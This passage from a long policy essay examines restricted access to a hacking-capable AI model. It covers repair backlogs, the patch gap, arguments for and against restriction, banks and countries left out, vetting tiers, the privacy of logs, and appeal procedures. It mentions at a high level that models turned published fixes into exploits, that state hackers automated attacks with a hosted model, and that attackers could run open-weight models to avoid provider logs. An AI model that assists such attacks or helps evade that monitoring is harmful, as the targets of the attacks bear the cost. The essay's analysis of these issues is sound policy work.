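| About 10% disclosed, under 1% fixed | Progress by September | All the flaws found, including undisclosed ones |
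| 217 fixed, 4,866 more reported | Entries in the ledger in November | Flaws reported to maintainers |

The 217 repairs are about 4.3% of the 5,083 flaws in the ledger's two categories. Garrity's share is lower mainly because he also counts undisclosed flaws, which maintainers could hardly have fixed. If 10% of all flaws were disclosed and under 1% were fixed, maintainers had fixed under a tenth of the disclosed flaws. That is consistent with 4.3%, although the two counts are two months apart and may define disclosure differently.

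Mozilla alone reported more repairs than are marked as fixed in the whole ledger, so the ledger must leave out many repairs that partners made to their own software. Partners could therefore have fixed much more than 2% of what they found, the figure obtained by dividing 217 by 10,000.

The number of serious flaws is uncertain too. According to Garrity, Mythos rated about 90% of the flaws it found as high severity, while the maintainers put the share closer to 60%. If the partners' 10,000 flaws were overrated to the same extent, about 6,700 of them would be serious by the maintainers' standards.

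The main constraint on fixing software flaws is people's time. Somebody has to confirm that each report is correct, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and maintainers of open-source software often do this in their spare time. On 8 October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects, and nobody reviews the reports before they are sent. The scans help projects that have nobody to look for flaws, but may only add to the backlog at projects that are already behind.

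The ledger records 217 repairs in about seven months, or 31 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about 13 years to fix the other 4,866. The work should take less time than that, since some reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial and models are getting better at writing repairs. But another month of restriction would have added only about 31 repairs. Paying more people to make repairs could have achieved more than a longer delay.

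A security fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they send out the update, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this risk on Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have had to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website. But a company that finds hundreds of flaws with a restricted model now also has to ship its fixes faster than before.

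### Whether restricting Mythos was worth it

Some critics think Mythos Preview was never exceptional enough to need restricting. In an independent test, all eight open-weight models tried identified one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. One of the models was very small and cost 11 cents per million tokens to run.

The tests are good evidence that cheap models could detect the flaw, but weaker evidence that those models could have replaced Mythos Preview, because the testers already knew which flaw they were looking for. Finding an unknown flaw in millions of lines of code is much harder, and so is turning a flaw into a working attack.

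Anthropic's own results also give the critics some support. In a test on code from Firefox, without some of the browser's usual protections, Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of attempts. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, and when the testers removed those, its success rate fell below 5%. Developers had already repaired both flaws, so the 72.4% rate is weak evidence of what the model could do to an up-to-date browser.

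AISI's tests are harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. A model can be much better than a cheap rival at attacks with many steps, even if both make the same discovery.

Other critics accept that the model was powerful but think restricting access is futile because the ability spreads anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, when the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren was right about the trend but early. When GLM-5.2 came out that month, CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro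 did not appear until four months later.

RUSI objects that the argument over closed models distracts from much of the danger. Tools and the operator's skill matter as well as the model, and many organisations still lack basic protections such as strong sign-in checks and resistance to phishing. The group that got into Mythos Preview, for example, used a contractor's access and a lucky guess about a location.

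Lambert took the strongest position against the restriction. A few weeks before the end of October, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more break-ins and that existing trends would have sped up, but without a sudden change in the level of risk. As evidence, he pointed out that little had visibly happened in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

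A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". The specialists who respond to break-ins were reportedly overstretched. On 30 October Lambert mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for an expensive period of turbulence.

His evidence also comes from a case where defenders had a head start. Mozilla and other partners had been repairing their software for months by the time GLM-5.3 was available. The calm that followed may mean that publishing Mythos Preview in April would have been harmless, or that the delay worked. OpenAI faced the same ambiguity in 2019, when nobody seemed to misuse GPT-2.

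The case for restriction depends on people using the delay to fix flaws. Mozilla did, and a flaw it repaired in April was no longer there for Kimi to find in November. For a maintainer who has not yet opened the reports, the delay only postponed the danger. A head start also helps less when repairs are slow. A browser can update within weeks, but replacing a weak form of encryption across banks and governments can take years. That may be one reason Anthropic chose a different approach to codebreaking. According to Martin, it said on 8 December that it would block all customers, vetted or not, from using Claude to break encryption.

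The logs that providers keep of hosted models may also deter people who fear being identified, and they can help investigators when someone does attempt misuse. Logs evidently do not deter everyone. RUSI mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Anthropic could describe the operation in such detail because the group had used a model that Anthropic hosted.

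This deterrent also weakens once a good enough alternative is available. A criminal who worries about logs can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented or stolen computers, where Moonshot can't monitor them. Logs will then mostly catch people who are careless, who lack the skill to run their own model, or who need something that only the newest closed models can do. That may still be a large group, since many criminals use whatever is easiest.

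### How to tell whether restriction reduced harm

Researchers could test the value of the head start by having Kimi K3.1 Pro attack the versions of important programs that people were running in April and in November. If it broke into far more of the April versions, the repairs in between had made a difference. Comparing companies that had access to Mythos Preview with similar companies that did not would help separate Mythos Preview's contribution from that of ordinary maintenance.

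Ament and colleagues did part of this work by running an open-weight model against several releases of one browser. They measured the danger of slow updates, but not how many attacks earlier repairs had prevented. The full comparison would need the cooperation of Glasswing's partners, most of whom have not said which flaws they fixed or when.

The available counts of software flaws are easy to misread. According to the French technology site Clubic, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. One would expect such a rise whether defenders were making good use of their models or software was becoming more dangerous.

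VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws that attackers exploit is closer to a measure of harm. That share stayed near 1.4%, but if the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited doubled too. At 1.4%, a total of 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, while the 2025 total would include under 700. These counts still don't show how much damage each exploited flaw caused, or whether the attacker used AI.

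Deterrence is harder to measure because people who were put off leave no trace. Providers could publish how many accounts they ban for hacking, how many of the banned users return, and how long each stays undetected. Journalists made one such figure public when they reported that the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview for at least two weeks.

An interrupted time series, the method Preusch and colleagues used for clozapine, could compare the trend in serious break-ins before and after Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Insurers and incident-response firms have some of the data, but as of early December it covered only a month after the release, and attackers need time to build tools around a new model. Investigators also seldom know which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own computers.

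## Who is shut out, and who is accountable

Early access to a model helps only the organisations that receive it. In April 2026 Mozilla could repair Firefox with Mythos Preview, while a bank in Frankfurt had to work with weaker models because it was not on Anthropic's list. The bank had no way to appeal, though it was no less honest than Mozilla.

### Banks that had to wait

JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from its launch, and other large American banks soon began testing it. No European bank was on the list that spring, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

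Frank Elderson, who helps lead banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), called Mythos a "game-changer" in May. In the ECB interview *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), he said lack of access was no excuse for inaction. He wanted banks to look for flaws using the AI tools they already had, and to fix even minor ones at once, because Mythos could quickly combine several of them into a serious attack.

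If banks could do useful work with existing tools, they lost only Mythos's advantage over the next best model available to them. They also benefited whenever Anthropic's partners repaired widely used browsers and operating systems. But those repairs did not fix flaws in the banks' own programs, some of them decades old, which outsiders cannot inspect.

The ECB planned to ask American banks that had Mythos to share what they had learned with European banks, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Anthropic also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). A bank can learn from a briefing what kinds of flaws to expect, but it still has to find them.

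Diplomacy may also have affected who got access. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that three Japanese banks got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Anthropic had meanwhile refused EU regulators access, though OpenAI offered them its latest model. The timing does not prove that the meeting led to the banks' access. If it did, a bank's access depended partly on its government's relations with the US government, which have no bearing on how safely the bank would use the model.

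British banks did little better. In July only a very small number had access, mainly the British arms of American lenders, according to Harriet Rees, a government adviser and the chief information officer of Starling Bank. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, also reports that big British lenders had no date for getting access. Anthropic replied that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States and was working with the US government to widen access. Neither Anthropic nor the US government had to tell a British bank why it was still waiting.

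AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5 by 10 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) notes that this was three months after the launch. Anthropic had already released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1. Less than eight weeks later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British testers found comparable to Mythos 5, so ENISA had missed most of the head start that access at launch would have given it.

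In April a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model at a conference in Singapore, and Anthropic declined. China's embassy in Washington said it did not know of the request and denied any link to the Chinese government. American officials told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Anthropic had good reason for caution, since it had recently accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of using Claude to automate attacks. But the refusal kept the model from Chinese hospitals and power companies, which need to repair their software too.

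### People who cannot qualify

A freelance security researcher can get access to the defensive tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies reserve their attack-testing tiers for organisations. Their preference is understandable, because a firm has contracts, managers and a reputation to protect. But it excludes freelancers regardless of their skill or honesty, even if they have a better record of finding flaws than a small firm that qualifies.

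Individuals also bear risks that a company's administrator would handle for its staff. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Its support staff cannot restore routine access. This makes the account hard to steal, but a freelancer who loses every sign-in method and key in a house fire could be locked out for good.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system, expects smaller and poorer institutions to carry a disproportionate burden. Some costs of defence, such as software licences and dealing with regulators, do not shrink with the size of the bank, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Vetting adds another such cost. If qualifying for a programme took $50,000 of staff time and new security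 controls, a bank with 10,000 employees would pay $5 per employee and one with 50 employees would pay $1,000.

People in regions where a programme does not operate cannot apply. OpenAI makes no exception for researchers with excellent credentials. Some of these people will download an open-weight model or buy access from a reseller, as the virologists did in regions Anthropic does not serve. The original provider then knows less about them than if it had let them apply.

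OpenAI's specialised biology models are open only to institutions, so a scientist can lose access the day her contract ends, even though her knowledge and intentions have not changed.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In June 2026 RUSI described fragmentation, exclusion and capture as three consequences of treating access to models as a national security issue. Events in the following months are a partial test of each.

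RUSI uses "fragmentation" to mean that each company and government sets its own tiers, with no shared criteria and no remedy for people who are denied access. The companies' schemes have since become more alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer individuals a tier for defensive work and offer organisations that test attacks a less restricted one. But the two companies ask for different evidence, and a security firm that wants both companies' models has to go through two sets of checks.

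Governments have moved further apart. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, on the grounds that the companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). RUSI's worry looks justified here, because the British institute has produced much of the best public evidence on what these models can do, and making it wait could leave everyone less informed.

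According to RUSI, exclusion affects every country except the United States and pushes those countries towards national or open-weight models. So far most allies have faced delays rather than permanent refusals, but the wait can start again with each new model. The ESRB warned in July that EU institutions could not assume early access to future models, and that unequal access among those institutions could become permanent.

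The clearest response came from Mistral, a French AI company. By May it was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). BNP Paribas, the eurozone's largest bank by assets, was among those helping develop the model. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners a month later, so Anthropic's own choice of partners was enough to start the search for an alternative.

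In October Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, a general model with strong cybersecurity skills. The company published the weights by the end of the month, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported. A bank can run the model on its own servers, where no foreign company or government can switch it off. Mistral argues that losing a model during an attack is a serious security risk.

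Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing real software flaws and then repairing them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the scores reflect whether a model will do the task as well as how skilled it is. Still, a bank that cannot get those refusals lifted may be better off with a less skilled model that will do the work.

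Mistral used access control too. Before it published the weights, it gave vetted partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions. It trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, so Europe's alternative to American models still depends on American hardware, which the US government can also restrict.

Other national projects are weaker evidence for RUSI's prediction. A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model around the time of the June directive. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, before Mythos was public. Governments had other reasons to want their own models, such as better support for local languages, and the American restrictions probably strengthened an existing trend.

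Some governments were also less alarmed than RUSI expected. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that the most advanced models matter for research and cybersecurity, but that these uses make up a small share of demand. It planned to work with several providers and make the most of the models that remained available. This is sensible for a country that mostly needs help with office work and public services, though less reassuring for a bank whose attackers have a better model than its defenders.

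RUSI uses "capture" to mean governments shaping what AI companies sell. A company that negotiates alone with Washington has little power to refuse, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June. In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that report, includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

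Officials gain further influence because companies value a place on the federal partner list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that wants to join the list, or stay on it, has a reason not to criticise the people who control it.

Capture is still incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own application schemes, and Anthropic describes joint vetting with the government only for its most permissive tier. The secrecy may also help large AI companies at the expense of small ones. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the federal framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. But Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt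 lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts lower-cost open models from review. That could leave a small company with a closed model worst off, because it might face a review under rules it has never seen.

### What a company gains by restricting its model

A company that holds back a model for safety can also profit from doing so. Scarcity attracts attention, and RUSI notes that some people saw the launch of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Early partners may build their security work around the model and find it hard to switch later. Restricting access also gives competitors fewer chances to collect the model's answers and train a copy on them.

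The companies can reply that restriction costs them money. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview and offered participants up to $100 million of free use. In June it released Fable, which gave the public most of the abilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. By October it was taking applications for Mythos. OpenAI objected when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that scarcity is not always good for business.

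Some people with no commercial interest also supported Anthropic's decision. Christine Lagarde, then president of the ECB, praised the company for limiting access, even though the banks she helped oversee were among those left out. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, praised it too.

A restriction can serve both safety and profit, and outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can see whether it keeps the restriction once the safety reason weakens. Since 4 November, anyone has been able to download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. If Anthropic still tightly restricted Mythos 5 a year from now, safety would be a less convincing explanation. Anthropic could make its motives easier to judge by stating which harm each restriction prevents and what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction.

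Competition limits how much a company can gain from keeping access scarce. OpenAI won goodwill in Brussels by offering access that Anthropic had refused, and Mistral advertises that its model does work other companies' models decline. Competition could also lead companies to loosen checks they ought to keep, since a customer turned away by one provider may buy from another.

### The privacy cost of verified questions

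Identity verification links every sensitive question to a named person. A log of a security tester's questions can amount to a list of unrepaired flaws in her clients' systems, and a vaccine researcher's log may contain a year of unpublished ideas. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government with a court order could obtain either log. Some people with good reasons to ask, such as a journalist investigating a government's weapons programme, will decide not to apply for access, so counts of refused applications will not include them.

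Providers keep logs to detect attacks spread over many requests and to help investigators. A log does not show what someone did with an answer, and it prevents nothing unless a person or program examines it in time.

Deleting logs sooner leaves less for a thief to steal, but it also leaves investigators with less evidence. Anthropic, for example, has a 30-day limit on logs for its Mythos-class models. If an attacker sent one request every three days for four months, the company would receive 40 requests but never hold more than about ten at once, so it could miss the pattern.

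The provider could delete the text after 30 days but keep a count of how often its classifier flagged each account. This would expose much less about the user and still reveal a slow attack. But a user could not challenge an old flag, because the text that would clear her would be gone.

An automated classifier can reduce the need to store text by checking each request as it arrives and saving only the result. OpenAI offers some customers Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep their requests, and joining Daybreak does not change that setting. To use GPT-6 Cyber, these customers must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing. No automated system removes the trade-off, however, because somebody has to read a doubtful request to tell whether the classifier was wrong.

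Alternatively, a professional body could check a virologist's certificate and give her a digital credential that proves she is qualified without naming her. The AI company would see the same pseudonym each time, so it could link her requests and ban her. Only the professional body would know who she was, and it could require a court order before telling anyone.

This would protect her from a leak at the AI company, but not completely. In a small field, her questions alone may identify her, and the protection would disappear if the company and the professional body combined their records. The professional body would also have to give each person only one credential, or a banned user could return under a new pseudonym.

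### What a fair procedure would require

A person refused a credential that affects her work should be able to find out what the rules were, why she failed, when she will get an answer and who can correct a mistake. Somebody outside the organisation should also check whether it applies its rules consistently. None of the main American schemes offers all of this:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's cyber programme | Federal partner list |
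|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Account requirements, but not how OpenAI weighs risk | A list of the evidence applicants need | None |
| Reasons | Names a lapsed security requirement, but gives no details of a failed identity check | Unclear | None published |
| Deadline | None | Targets of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team | None published for choosing partners |
| Appeal | Sometimes another attempt, but support staff cannot change a decision | A new application after seven days | None published |
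| Outside audit | None published | None published | None published |

Anthropic does best on criteria and deadlines. The federal list does worst, although it is the only one of the three that a government runs. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework behind the list. Officials may have good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, but that does not justify hiding how a hospital can apply to become a partner.

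Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal, because the same organisation applies the same rules and may repeat its mistake. The need for an appeal is clearest when the organisation was at fault. For example, some Daybreak users lost access because of a verification error by OpenAI, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

Giving reasons is harder, since a detailed explanation of a failed check helps forgers. The company could tell the applicant which requirement she failed and give the details only to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could then overturn the decision without publishing how the check works.

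RUSI proposes starting with minimum rules on what companies and governments must disclose, including what triggers a review and what a "trusted partner" has to show. Formal standards could follow. It also asks whether the government's 30 days of early access is the shortest period a security review needs or just what could be negotiated. Others could judge this if officials published how long their reviews took.

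Existing regulators could provide some oversight. Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and a British government adviser, suggested that Britain could designate AI companies as "critical" suppliers to the financial sector, as it had just done with four American cloud companies. Financial regulators could then examine whether banks depend too heavily on the AI companies. But they might not be able to make a company give a particular bank access, and the designation would not help freelancers.

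An outside audit could help all applicants and would show companies how often they refuse qualified people. An auditor could pick 200 refusals at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If 150 of those applicants turned out to be qualified, about 75% of all refusals would be mistakes, give or take six percentage points. The auditor could also compare refusal rates for applicants from different countries who submitted similar evidence. A difference would not prove favouritism, but the company would have to explain it.
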